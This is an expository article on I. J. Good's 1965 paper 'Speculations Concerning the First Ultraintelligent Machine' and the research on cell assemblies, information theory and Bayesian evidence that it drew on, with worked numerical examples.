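# I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine and the machine intelligence research of its day

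## The paper, its author and the ideas it takes for granted

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good, is a 58-page paper from 1965 about how people might build a machine cleverer than themselves. It is now famous for one paragraph near the beginning, in which Good predicts an "intelligence explosion". Most of the rest is about memory and meaning: how to find a document in a library, how a brain finds a word, and what physical form a thought might take in a brain or a machine.

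Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good had been publishing versions of this idea since 1951, but later writers quote the 1965 wording. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers reproduces it on the first page of *The Singularity* as the basic argument for an explosion of machine intelligence.

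### Publication and contents

The paper came out in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series of books of survey articles. Alt and Rubinoff (1965) edited the volume for Academic Press in New York. The paper runs from page 31 to page 88, directly after Claude Walston's survey of information retrieval, according to the contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, 1965).

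Catalogues give slightly different dates for the paper. Library records of the volume and Virginia Tech's repository record for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) give the copyright as 1965. The publisher's sales page for *Advances in Computers* (1966) gives January 1, 1966, which looks more like a database default than the actual publication date. Good had finished writing well before either date. In a note on the first page, he dates the first draft to April 1963 and the "slightly amended" version to May 1964.

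Given that note, Good probably wrote most of the paper in the United States, although he signed it from Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton in Berkshire. His curriculum vitae, which Virginia Tech (2004) has online, says he started that joint post in 1964. In 1963 he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defense research organization, and he thanks a typist there in the paper.

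The table below follows the paper's list of contents. Each length runs from the start of one section to the start of the next, so it is accurate to within about a page.

| Section | Subject | First page | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | 31 | 2 |
| 2 | Ultraintelligent machines and what they would be worth | 33 | 4 |
| 3 | Communication as "regeneration", the replacement of a noisy signal by the clean one it most probably came from | 37 | 3 |
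| 4 | Ways of representing meaning | 40 | 3 |
| 5 | Recall and the retrieval of documents | 43 | 11 |
| 6 | Cell assemblies and subassemblies | 54 | 20 |
| 7 | Meaning in terms of assemblies | 74 | 3 |
| 8 | Why meaning saves storage | 77 | 1 |
| 9 | Conclusions | 78 | 2 |
| 10 | Mathematical appendix | 80 | 3 |
| 11 | References | 83 | 6 |

In the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory, a cell assembly is a large group of nerve cells that fires as a unit and represents one idea. Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected part of an assembly that stays active after the whole has stopped firing. Sections 5 and 6, on retrieval and on these assemblies, take up 31 pages, more than half the paper. The section that defines the ultraintelligent machine and puts a value on it takes up four pages, and much of that is about cost, chess programs and hardware.

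Good considered the long sections relevant to the short one. He writes in his second sentence that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He meant his theory of memory as a step toward a design, though he warns that he has no blueprint.

### I. J. Good

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was the son of a London watchmaker and jeweler. According to Amstat News (2020), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, he won a Smith's Prize at Cambridge, a university award for graduate work in mathematics, and took his doctorate there in 1941 with a thesis on fractional dimension. In May 1941 he reported to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. He worked first under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher and then, from 1943, on a teleprinter cipher with Colossus, an early electronic computer.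 The statistician Sandy Zabell (2023) argues in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that Good, a pure mathematician, acquired from Turing his lifelong Bayesian approach to statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. After the war Good spent three years at Manchester University and eleven at Government Communications Headquarters, the British signals intelligence agency. He once described his work at the agency as pointless but harmless, according to the statistician D. R. Cox (2013) in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*. He later worked at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, at an American consultancy and at Oxford, before taking a permanent research chair in Virginia in 1967. A short job in 1958 or 1959 bears directly on the 1965 paper. Good spent a few weeks as a consultant to IBM, where he worked on information retrieval and evaluated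 the Perceptron, an artificial nerve net.

Good revealed nothing of his wartime work until 1976. A reader of the paper in 1965 could see that he was a Bayesian, which was unfashionable then, but could not tell that Bayesian methods had already worked against German ciphers. Cox writes that British statisticians knew Good's work and thought it very original, but that it was too far from the mainstream of the time for them to absorb easily.

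### Nerve cells

Good assumes the reader knows roughly how a neuron, or nerve cell, works. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses along a fiber to other neurons. The junction where one neuron acts on the next is called a synapse. Good estimates that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses.

Synapses differ in strength, and a neuron fires only when the pulses arriving within a short interval add up to some minimum, its threshold. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 2 and three incoming synapses, each of strength 1. A pulse at one synapse does not make it fire, but pulses at any two together do. If the strength of the first synapse rises to 2, a pulse there is enough by itself. The same input now produces a different output, though the wiring is unchanged, and this is the sense in which a net of neurons can learn.

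All the synapses in the example so far are excitatory. Others are inhibitory, and a pulse arriving at one of them counts against firing. In one illustrative calculation, Good assumes that a single active inhibitory synapse outweighs any number of excitatory ones. If the neuron above had a fourth synapse of this kind, a pulse there would stop it from firing even while the other three were active. Inhibition is important in the paper because, without it, activity in a densely connected net could spread from cell to cell until the whole net was firing.

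An artificial neuron is any device, or any piece of a program, that does the same sum.

### Probability

The other half of the background needed to read the paper comes from statistics. Suppose a small library holds 1,000 documents, 20 of them about chess. The word "opening" occurs in 10 of the chess documents and in 49 of the other 980. The probability that a document chosen at random is about chess is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If the document contains "opening", it must be one of 59, of which 10 are about chess, so the probability rises to about 17%. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, and is usually written P(chess | opening).

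Bayes' theorem gets to the same figure from the opposite direction:

P(chess | opening) = P(opening | chess) × P(chess) / P(opening) = 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.059 ≈ 0.17

The formula is useful when it is easy to find out how often chess documents use a word, but the librarian wants to know how often documents that use the word are about chess. The 2% is the initial, or prior, probability, and the 17% is the final probability.

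Another version is handier for choosing between two hypotheses. Half of the chess documents contain "opening", compared with a twentieth of the others, so the word is ten times as probable if the document is about chess. Finding it multiplies the odds on chess by ten, from 1 to 49 up to 10 to 49. The multiplier is the Bayes factor, and Good calls its logarithm the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is convenient when the evidence arrives in many small pieces. Turing's section at Bletchley Park scored its evidence in decibans, ten times the logarithm to base 10, so "opening" would be worth 10 decibans. The scores had one decimal place until Good pointed out that most of them would shrink to a single digit in units of half a deciban. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, he told the statistician David Banks (1996) that this must have halved the time the work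 took.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic when there are documents to count, but statisticians disagreed about what a probability means when there is nothing to count. Cox sets out three answers: a physical property of systems that behave regularly in the aggregate, the degree of belief that a rational person ought to have on given information, or the belief that a particular person does have, so long as it is consistent with that person's other beliefs. Good favored the third but accepted a role for the others, and all three appear in the paper. He says there that a rational person should take account of both initial probabilities and weights of evidence in every practical inference, and admits that statisticians who agreed were still in a minority. One of his examples is a trick for selling a speech synthesizer, which is to tell listeners in advance what the machine will say so that they find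 it easy to understand.

Counting is unreliable when the sample is small. Suppose the librarian had looked at only a handful of chess documents and none contained "opening". The estimate of P(opening | chess) would be zero, and Bayes' theorem would then rule out chess for every document containing that word. Good names estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred as one of the main difficulties of the subject, and he wrote a separate monograph about it.

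### Information

Good measures the information in a statement by the negative logarithm of its probability, −log₂ *p* when the unit is the bit. The statement that a fair coin came down heads carries 1 bit, since *p* is 1/2. Three heads in a row have a probability of 1/8 and carry 3 bits, because the amounts for independent events add up. The less probable a statement is, the more information it carries, and a certain statement carries none.

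In the library, the statement "this document is about chess" carries 5.64 bits of information when its probability is 2%, but only 2.56 bits once the word "opening" has turned up. The difference, 3.08 bits, is the mutual information between the subject and the word. Good uses the term for the logarithm of the factor by which learning one event multiplies the probability of the other, here about 8.5. The factor is 8.5 rather than 10 because the comparison is with the whole library, including the chess documents. This usage is a little unusual, because Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication, worked with averages over all possible messages, whereas Good's quantity belongs to one particular pair of events.

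With this notation Bayes' theorem becomes an addition. For a document D and a word W,

log P(D | W) = log P(D) + I(D : W)

where I(D : W) is the mutual information. Good concedes that this is only the old theorem in new symbols. What he likes about it is that the separate terms might correspond to physical mechanisms, such as the strengths of the associations between memory traces in a brain. A neuron adds up its inputs, and in this form so does Bayes' theorem. Much of the paper's long middle depends on that resemblance, which is suggestive but is not evidence that brains work this way.

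### Two routes to a thinking machine

People who wanted to build an intelligent machine in the early 1960s could try to imitate the nervous system with a net of artificial neurons that learned by changing the strengths of its connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a family of such nets, known as the Perceptron. Another approach, heuristic programming, was to program an ordinary computer to solve problems using rules of thumb and selective search.

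Good said in his 1993 interview with Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by Hebb had provoked him to write the paper, and that he had thought neural networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. In the paper he favors neural networks more strongly. He expects the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thinks it will probably have to be "ultraparallel", his word for a machine with a vast number of parts working at once. He allows that a machine made of reliable components might just manage without this. In the design he assumes, an ordinary computer handles the more formal operations for the net.

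## 1943 to 1957: theories of memory as groups of nerve cells

Good set out to modify a theory that Hebb published in 1949 to explain how people can lose a large part of the brain and still think well. Within eight years, one of Hebb's students had found a serious flaw in it and proposed a repair, and a group at IBM had tried the theory on a computer. The underlying question was whether a memory depends on particular cells or on a large group of them.

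### Neurons as logic

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts gave the simplest account of what a net of neurons can do. A neuron either fires or does not, so they treated each firing as a statement that is either true or false. Time in their model moves in steps. If neurons A and B each have a synapse of strength 1 on a third neuron with a threshold of 2, the third neuron's firing means "A and B both fired one step earlier", or "A and B" for short. With a threshold of 1, it would mean "A or B". An inhibitory synapse supplies "not".

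McCulloch and Pitts found that logical expressions can describe the behavior of every net, though nets with loops require additional logical tools. Conversely, for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes.

The loops let a net with fixed wiring hold a memory for as long as activity keeps going round them. If a neuron with a threshold of 1 sends its output back to its own input, a single pulse from outside makes it fire at every step from then on. Its firing shows that a pulse arrived at some time in the past, but not when.

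There is some doubt about who deserves credit for the 1943 work. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture at IBM, Good says that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told him it rested on Wiener's earlier unpublished work.

Real neurons turned out to be more complicated than the logical ones. *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* reports that by the early 1960s physiologists had found spontaneously active neurons in most parts of the mammalian nervous system, and had found that inhibitory pulses add up just as excitatory ones do. A bigger difficulty for explaining memory was that brains seem to tolerate far more damage than small logical nets, in which cutting one neuron can change what the whole net computes.

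### Lashley's rats

Much of the evidence on brain damage came from the American psychologist Karl Lashley. Beach (1961), in *Karl Spencer Lashley*, calls him a "famous theorist who specialized in disproving theories, including his own". Lashley began by looking for where in the brain a rat stores what it has learned.

W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes the method. A hungry white rat finds its way through a maze by trial and error and gets food at the end. It makes fewer false turns with each run, so the number of false turns is an objective measure of learning. Lashley trained the rats on a maze and one other simple task, and Shepherd Franz, who had done similar work before, removed selected parts of their brains. Lashley and Franz found little evidence that the habits were stored in any one part of the brain, and reported this in two papers in 1917. Lashley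 then learned to do the surgery himself and continued the work alone.

Lashley summed up 33 years of this research in a 1950 article called "In Search of the Engram". An engram is the physical trace of a memory. The location of the damage to a rat's cortex had made little difference to how well the rat performed or relearned a task, but the amount of cortex removed had mattered. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley concluded that memories are spread out within functional areas of the cortex and that a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output.

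The loss of the maze habit grows with the size of the injury and hardly depends on its position, which suggests that the habit depends on many nerve cells spread widely through the brain. If it were a single chain of connections from the rat's senses to its legs, a cut across the chain would abolish the habit and a cut anywhere else would leave it intact.

Another possible explanation is that a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, and that each of these has its own local memory. A larger injury would then do more harm because it destroyed more of these memories. The maze experiments are therefore strong evidence against a single chain, but they don't by themselves show that every memory is spread over many cells.

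Lashley had no mechanism to replace the chain. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he wrote that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible", though he added that it does sometimes occur.

### Hebb's rule

Hebb's book, *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), came out a year before Lashley's article, but Lashley had already read and criticized much of the manuscript. Hebb started from a human version of the problem with the rats. One man had an IQ of 160 or higher after surgeons removed a prefrontal lobe. A woman scored 115, better than two-thirds of the population, after losing the entire right half of her cortex. Hebb proposed that a concept, once formed, can survive damage that would have prevented it from forming. He saw that he still had to say what a concept physically is.

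One existing kind of theory held that the cortex works like a telephone exchange, and that learning connects sensory cells to motor cells. Another, field theory, held that the pattern of excitation across a more or less uniform medium matters, and particular connections do not. Hebb complained that neither allowed for the delay between a stimulus and the response, during which an animal may be thinking. His own theory kept the connections but used them mainly to join cells inside the brain to one another, so that activity could continue there by itself for a while.

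Hebb's basic assumption is that if cell A is close enough to excite cell B and repeatedly takes part in firing it, "some growth process or metabolic change" makes A more effective at firing B. He thought the most likely change was the growth of synaptic knobs, the swellings where the fiber of one cell touches the next. He admitted that there was no direct evidence for this, but pointed out that the rest of his theory depends only on the general rule.

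But growth takes time, and people can sometimes permanently remember something they met only once and briefly. Hebb therefore supposed that memory has two kinds of trace. Activity circulating in loops of nerve cells holds the memory at first, and if the activity lasts long enough, the synapses grow and make the memory permanent.

### How an assembly forms

Hebb worked out the theory for vision. The first visual area of the cortex preserves the layout of the image on the retina, so neighboring points in the image excite neighboring cells. The layout is lost in the next area, where a particular sight still fires a particular set of cells, but those cells are scattered among unrelated ones.

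Suppose A and B are two of these scattered cells, and that by chance A has a synapse on a third cell, E, which has a synapse on B. Each time the sight recurs, A helps to fire E and becomes better at firing it. E then fires reliably at about the same time as B, and the synapse from E to B strengthens too. If B also excites a cell D, which leads back to B through a cell X, activity can circulate around this loop. Over many repetitions, many such links develop together and form a cell assembly.

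The connections in this account look suspiciously convenient. Hebb replied that with so many cells and fibers, even an improbable arrangement will occur often. He cited an estimate of 1,300 synaptic knobs on a single cell in the spinal cord, and experiments in which each patch of about one square millimeter in the second visual area had connections with the whole of that area.

A simple loop of neurons could not sustain activity for long, because a neuron cannot fire again immediately after firing. The physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó had argued that activity in a short loop could hardly last a hundredth of a second. Hebb's assembly is more like an irregular three-dimensional lattice. When activity returns to a path that is still recovering, it can take another, and the first may be ready again by the time the second is exhausted. Hebb suggested that an assembly could therefore stay active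 for half a second or even a second.

Hebb had no measurement of that figure from nerve cells, so he chose it to match psychologists' estimates of how long a single perception lasts before attention wanders. The agreement between the length of a thought and the life of an assembly is therefore not evidence for his theory.

The alternative paths also provide an answer to the puzzle about brain damage. If excitation can reach a point in the assembly by five routes and any three are enough, losing one or two makes no difference. A well-practiced assembly should withstand damage especially well, because its stronger synapses mean that fewer fibers have to act at once. An assembly's membership also changes as cells that cannot keep time with the rest drop out and others join, processes Hebb called fractionation and recruitment.

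### From assemblies to thoughts

In Hebb's theory, a thought is a "phase sequence", a series of assemblies in which each helps to set off the next. His example is learning to see a triangle. Looking repeatedly at the three corners builds three assemblies, *a*, *b* and *c*. The corners come into view in quick succession, so one assembly is often still active when the next begins, and the overlap gradually produces a fourth assembly, *t*, for the triangle as a whole. After that, activity runs through a series such as *a–b–t–a–c–t*, with attention shifting between the whole and its parts.

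Sensory input can arouse an assembly, and so can the assembly active just before it, but normally both contribute. Hebb calls the earlier assembly's contribution attention if it arrives along with the sensory input, and expectancy if it arrives first. He thus gave a physical meaning to two words that many psychologists of the time avoided as unscientific.

The activity lasts longer at each level of organization:

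| Activity | What it corresponds to | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| Simple closed loop | No complete idea | Less than 0.01 second |
| Cell assembly | One perception or idea | Up to 0.5 or 1 second |
| Phase cycle, a recurring group of assemblies | A concept held in mind | 1 to 5 or 10 seconds |
| Series of phase cycles | An attitude or interest | Minutes or longer |

Hebb's best evidence was that perception takes a surprisingly long time to learn. He reared 18 rats in complete darkness and then trained them to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. They needed between 40 and 190 trials, with an average of 129, while Lashley's normally reared rats had needed 21. In later tests Hebb's rats behaved like normal rats, so the darkness had apparently not damaged their sight. Hebb also cited reports of people born blind who gained their sight through surgery and at first had to count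 the corners of a figure to tell a square from a triangle.

These findings fit a theory in which assemblies form slowly through use. They would fit many other theories of perceptual learning equally well, and none of them shows loops of activity in the cortex.

Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, notes that later writers most often cite the synapse rule, but suggests that the cell assembly may be Hebb's most important contribution. The cell assembly was also the part of Hebb's work that Good needed.

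### Milner's repair

Peter Milner, a student of Hebb's at McGill University, noticed that the theory did not work as it stood. Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, kept Hebb's psychology but argued that a net built to Hebb's specifications has only two stable states, "full on" and "full off".

He explained why by comparing the cortex with a nuclear reactor. A reactor runs steadily when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. If the average rises to 1.001, the number of neutrons grows, but this growth pushes the average back down to one. In Hebb's cortex, growth in activity pushes the average up instead. A neuron firing alone will rarely fire another, but when many are active together, each may fire several more. A small increase in activity therefore causes a larger one, until every cell is firing as fast as it can and the cortex can't represent anything in particular.

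Hebb had left inhibition out of his theory. Milner attributed this to the physiology of the 1940s, when many researchers doubted that nerve cells could inhibit one another. By 1957, work by John Eccles and others had changed their minds. Recordings from the spinal cord indicated that certain cells with short fibers inhibit the larger cells around them. Milner assumed that the cortex has the same arrangement, with long-fibered cells that excite distant cells and short-fibered cells that inhibit their neighbors.

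If each long-fibered cell can fire ten others when nothing inhibits them, one active cell leads to ten, then to a hundred. But every cell that fires also sets off the inhibitory cells nearby, so more and more pulses reach cells that cannot fire. Eventually only one pulse in ten succeeds, so each active cell fires exactly one other and the total stays level. Inhibition grows when activity rises above this level and weakens when it falls below, which brings activity back to the level.

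This keeps the total activity steady but does not stop it from moving all over the cortex. Milner therefore also assumed that inhibitory cells connect less strongly to the cell that excites them than to that cell's neighbors. A firing cell then silences the cells around it, including those that might have led to its own inhibition, and can fire again when a pulse returns to it. The same group keeps re-exciting itself until its cells tire. As they slow down, the inhibition around them weakens, fresh cells start to fire and suppress the tired ones, and a different group quite suddenly becomes active.

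Milner acknowledged that much of this was assumption. More activity increases inhibition, but it also increases the summing of pulses, and he had no measurements to show which effect would be stronger. He therefore postulated that the numbers fall in the range where the net works as intended.

### Primed neurons

Hebb's theory also had difficulty explaining how people can associate thunder with lightning without confusing the two. If cells that fire together become more strongly connected, two assemblies that are often active together should merge into one.

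Milner's solution was a process he called priming. Pulses that reach a cell without firing it lower its threshold, and the effect takes many seconds to fade. Suppose that assembly B repeatedly follows assembly A. While A is active, it primes many cells that inhibition keeps from firing. When A stops, some of these cells fire along with B. After enough repetitions, they form strong connections with B's other cells and become part of B. From then on, when A stops, this small group of cells fires and can activate the rest of B. A only primes these linking cells, which belong to B, so each assembly keeps its identity.

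A familiar idea should therefore be easier to associate with something new. If 5% of an assembly's cells are enough to start the whole assembly, a link to it needs fewer cells than if it takes 20%. Priming also gives context a role, since several earlier assemblies can each contribute a little to a later one that none could start alone.

Milner compared priming with another possibility, that some cells of the first assembly keep firing after the main activity has moved on. He thought priming was more interesting. Good's subassemblies, which outlast the assembly they belong to, are closer to the other possibility.

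### The IBM simulation

Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956), in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, simulated nets of neurons on an IBM 704 to test both Hebb's theory and Milner's revision of it. Their paper appeared in September 1956, two months before *Psychological Review* received Milner's manuscript, so the IBM group presumably learned of the revision privately.

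Cell assemblies formed in the simulation from a net that started with no organization. The group also demonstrated a plausible mechanism for short-term memory and saw assemblies grow and fractionate as Hebb had predicted. But the assemblies did not act exactly as the theory required, and the group hoped to get better results by changing both the theory and the program.

Good cited this paper in his IBM lecture for a simple version of Milner's rule, in which most synapses within an assembly are excitatory and most synapses between assemblies are inhibitory. An assembly wired this way can sustain its own activity while suppressing other assemblies. Milner's 1957 paper is subtler, because its inhibitory cells act on any nearby cells, and competition between assemblies arises from the activity itself.

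IBM called the project Conceptor internally, according to the University of Groningen's *Conceptors for ruling nonlinear (neural) dynamics*. A program like this can show that a set of rules is enough to produce assemblies, but not that brains follow those rules. Researchers knew about this problem. McCulloch and Nathaniel Rochester, who led the project, took part in a discussion of brain simulation in the mid-1950s, and the headings listed in History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* include one on cell assemblies and another on what simulation proves.

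### Penfield and the region below the cortex

In Milner's model, the cortical cells in an assembly can fire one another only while they also receive a steady bombardment from an arousal system lower in the brain. More arousal increases cortical firing, speeds up learning and makes the activity more likely to be strong enough to move a muscle.

The Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield gave the lower brain a larger role. He operated on people with severe epilepsy while they were awake, and applied gentle electric currents to the brain to find out which part to remove. According to The Scientist's *Book Excerpt from The Idea of the Brain*, the current sometimes made patients relive a precise event, as vividly as in a waking dream. They heard a piano, a familiar song or a telephone conversation between relatives.

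This may not contradict Lashley, even though a current at one point brought back one particular scene. In Milner's version of the theory, a small fraction of an assembly's cells can set off the whole assembly, so an electrode in one place could revive a memory that is spread over many places. The patients also had epilepsy, and their brains may not have responded as healthy ones would.

Penfield proposed a control region because surgeons could remove large areas of cortex without making a patient unconscious, whereas damage to the upper brain stem, beneath the cortex, could abolish consciousness. He inferred that a system centered in the upper brain stem, with connections to both halves of the brain, coordinates what the cortex does, and he named it the centrencephalic system. The observation shows that consciousness depends on the brain stem. It is much weaker evidence that the brain stem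 controls the cortex, because damage would have the same effect if the brain stem only supplied something the cortex needs to function. Good adopted the idea anyway because he wanted something that could regulate the assemblies.

### Evidence and conjecture in 1957

By this time, physiologists had good evidence for several of the theory's assumptions. Nerve cells can fire with no stimulation except from the fluid around them, and electrical recordings show continuous brain activity with or without sensory input. A new stimulus therefore always reaches a brain that is already active, as Hebb had emphasized. Inhibition was no longer in serious dispute either, though the best recordings of local inhibition came from the spinal cord, and Milner had to extend them to the cortex by analogy.

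The synapse rule was still a guess. Milner kept it because physiologists had not discovered how learning works and he saw nothing against it. Priming and the self-protecting pattern of inhibition were also postulates. The assembly itself was an inference from behavior, supported by a simulation that only partly worked. Hebb had written that his own two central chapters, considered as neurophysiology, "go beyond the bounds of useful speculation", but he defended them as a guide to experiments in psychology. Good, who calls the theory both famous and speculative, wanted to use it in designing a machine, and he argued that the early stages of any project need the most speculation.

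## 1948 to 1961: information, probability and document retrieval

Hebb's theory described how a group of nerve cells might hold an idea, but not how a brain or a machine should choose between ideas when the evidence is incomplete. Good treated that choice as a problem in probability. By 1961 he could draw on communication engineering, his own statistics and some early experiments with mechanized libraries. In all three areas, researchers lacked the data to estimate every probability they needed.

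### Shannon's theory and its borrowers

Shannon published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948, while at Bell Telephone Laboratories. One of his questions was how many digits a channel must carry to convey the messages from a given source. Suppose a source sends the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Giving every letter a code of the same length takes two binary digits per letter. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1.75 on average, because the most common letter needs only one digit. This equals the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each letter. Shannon called that average the entropy of the source and proved that no code can use fewer binary digits per letter on average.

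Noise makes longer messages necessary, because a receiver can correct errors only if the message contains redundant digits. If a channel corrupts one digit in ten, sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%, but cuts the speed to a third. Shannon showed, to general surprise, that better codes can make errors as rare as desired at any speed below a fixed limit, the capacity of the channel.

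The receiver of a noisy signal has to infer which message most probably produced it, and Bayes' theorem can be used to do this. Philip Woodward, a British radar researcher, argued in the early 1950s that an ideal radar receiver would report the probability of a target at each distance and leave the decision to someone else. Probability could also be applied to language. In 1951 Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and concluded from their success that printed English carries only about one bit per letter, compared with nearly 4.8 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely.

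Psychologists took up the theory quickly, partly because it let them describe a stimulus by what else it might have been. George Miller and two colleagues played words to listeners through noise and reported in 1951 that people identified the same word more easily when they knew it came from a short list. At Cambridge, William Hick found in 1952 that the time people take to respond to one of several lights rises by roughly the same amount whenever the number of lights doubles. Good cites a memory experiment from the same tradition, in which people recalled strings of up to fifty words about as well when they were nonsense as when they were real prose, as long as each word was likely to follow the five before it.

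These experiments are good evidence that people use probabilities, but they give little evidence of how. Hick's result, for example, would look much the same if people kept halving the set of possible lights until one was left.

### The information in a sentence

Shannon had set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph company, for example, charges the same for a true message as for a false one. In 1952 the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel tried to account for meaning with a theory of semantic information, which measures what a sentence rules out.

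Carnap and Bar-Hillel used the example of a census of three people that records only whether each is male and whether each is young. These six yes-or-no facts allow 64 complete descriptions. The sentence "the first person is male" is true in 32 of them, so it rules out half. "The first person is male and young" rules out three-quarters. They offered two measures of how much a sentence rules out. One is the share of the possibilities it excludes, weighted by their probability, which gives 0.5 and 0.75 here. The other is −log₂ of the share that remains, which gives 1 bit and 2 bits and can be added across independent sentences. A contradiction excludes every possibility, so it has the greatest content. They accepted this odd consequence on the grounds that a contradiction asserts too much to be true.

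The difficulty is deciding how to weight the possible descriptions. Suppose there are two people and one property, being male. If all four descriptions are equally probable, learning that the first person is male leaves the probability for the second at 1/2, and evidence about some people never changes the probabilities for the rest. Carnap preferred to give equal probability to the three possible totals (no men, one man, two men) and then to divide the middle third equally between the two ways it can come about. Once the first person is known to be male, the probability that the second is male is then 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, and "The second person is male" carries 0.58 bits instead of 1. Both schemes are consistent, and logic alone is not enough to decide between them.

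Good avoided this by starting from somebody's initial degree of belief, which makes the information subjective. A logical probability of Carnap's kind would make it objective, though Good calls the existence of objective information "slightly more controversial". The drawback of his choice is that a machine that measures information this way has to start with some beliefs, which its designer must supply or let it learn.

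### Good's own tools

Good set out his approach in a short book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He defined reasoning as logic plus probability, and did not assume that people can attach an exact number to every belief. He held that probabilities are only partially ordered, so a person may be sure that one event is more probable than another but unable to compare either with a third.

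When numbers are available, weights of evidence can simply be added. In the library of 1,000 documents described earlier, the odds that a document is about chess start at 1 to 49, or −16.9 decibans. The word "opening" adds 10 decibans, bringing the total to −6.9. Another word of equal strength would bring it to 3.1, or odds of about 2 to 1 in favor. The addition is exact only if the two words occur independently of each other, both among the chess documents and among all the others.

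Mutual information, unlike weight of evidence, is symmetrical. Learning that a document is about chess raises the probability of "opening" from 5.9% to 50%, a factor of about 8.5, and "opening" raises the probability of chess by the same factor. Mutual information can also be negative, as it is between "opening" and documents that are not about chess.

Good's figure of 3.08 bits for chess and "opening" is far above Shannon's average, which is about 0.02 bits. That average covers all four cases, in which a document is or is not about chess and does or does not contain the word, and it is low because the great majority of documents are not about chess and do not contain the word. The average is useful to an engineer designing a channel for all the traffic, but someone considering one particular word needs to know how much information that word gives.

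### Things not yet seen

Good's best-known contribution to statistics dealt with events that had not yet been observed. He published it in the journal *Biometrika* in 1953 as "The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters". He credited Turing with the central idea but could not say that it came from codebreaking. The article uses unclassified examples, including moths in a light trap and chess openings in a magazine.

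Suppose a librarian notes the subjects of 100 requests:

| Times requested | Number of subjects | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 13 | 4 | 52 |

Turing's estimate of the probability that the next request will be for a new subject is the number of subjects requested exactly once, divided by the total number of requests. If 20 subjects have been requested exactly once in 100 requests, the estimate is 20%. Simple counting gives zero, which is wrong when new subjects keep turning up.

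This is because 20 of the 100 requests each have a subject that does not occur among the other 99. Each of those 20 would have surprised a librarian who had seen only the rest, so about one request in five is a surprise.

That 20% has to come from somewhere, and the same reasoning shows how much to take from the subjects already seen. A subject that has occurred *r* times should count as if it had occurred

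*r*\* = (*r* + 1) × *n*ᵣ₊₁ / *n*ᵣ

times, where *n*ᵣ is the number of subjects seen *r* times. A subject requested once counts as 2 × 8/20, or 0.8 of a request, so its probability is 0.8% and not 1%. A subject requested twice counts as 3 × 4/8, or 1.5.

The formula then breaks down. No subject in the table occurred four times, so one that occurred three times would count as 4 × 0/4, or zero. Real counts also have gaps like this once the numbers get small, and much of Good's article is about smoothing them before applying the formula. Even after smoothing, the method estimates only the total probability of the unseen subjects, here 20%. It does not show how to divide that between, say, beekeeping and ballistics. For that the librarian needs other knowledge, such as which subjects resemble the ones already in demand.

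### Uttley's machines

In the 1950s Albert Uttley, of the National Physical Laboratory near London, proposed that the nervous system works out conditional probabilities, and he built machines to show how. He and Good knew each other's work because both belonged to the Ratio Club, a small London dining club for people interested in cybernetics. Turing, Hick and Woodward were also members.

Uttley's design has a set of inputs, each either on or off, and a separate counter for every combination of them. Suppose one input stands for a bell and another for food. The bell's counter reads 20 and the counter for bell and food together reads 16, so the probability of food given the bell is 16/20, or 0.8. If the machine's threshold is 0.75, it responds to the bell alone as though food were present too. After ten more rings without food, the ratio has fallen to 16/30, about 0.53, and the machine no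 longer responds. Uttley pointed out the likeness to Pavlov's conditioned reflexes, which animals also acquire through repeated pairing and lose when the pairing ends.

Simple components can't easily divide, so it helps to store logarithms and subtract them. Good mentions a suggestion by Uttley and a colleague named Russell that a nerve might represent the information in an event, −log *P*, by a time delay. The difference between two delays is itself a delay, so a conditional probability would take almost no extra work to compute. Good saw that mutual information and weight of evidence could be represented the same way. He thought delay was one of several physical quantities that would work, and that a brain probably uses more than one.

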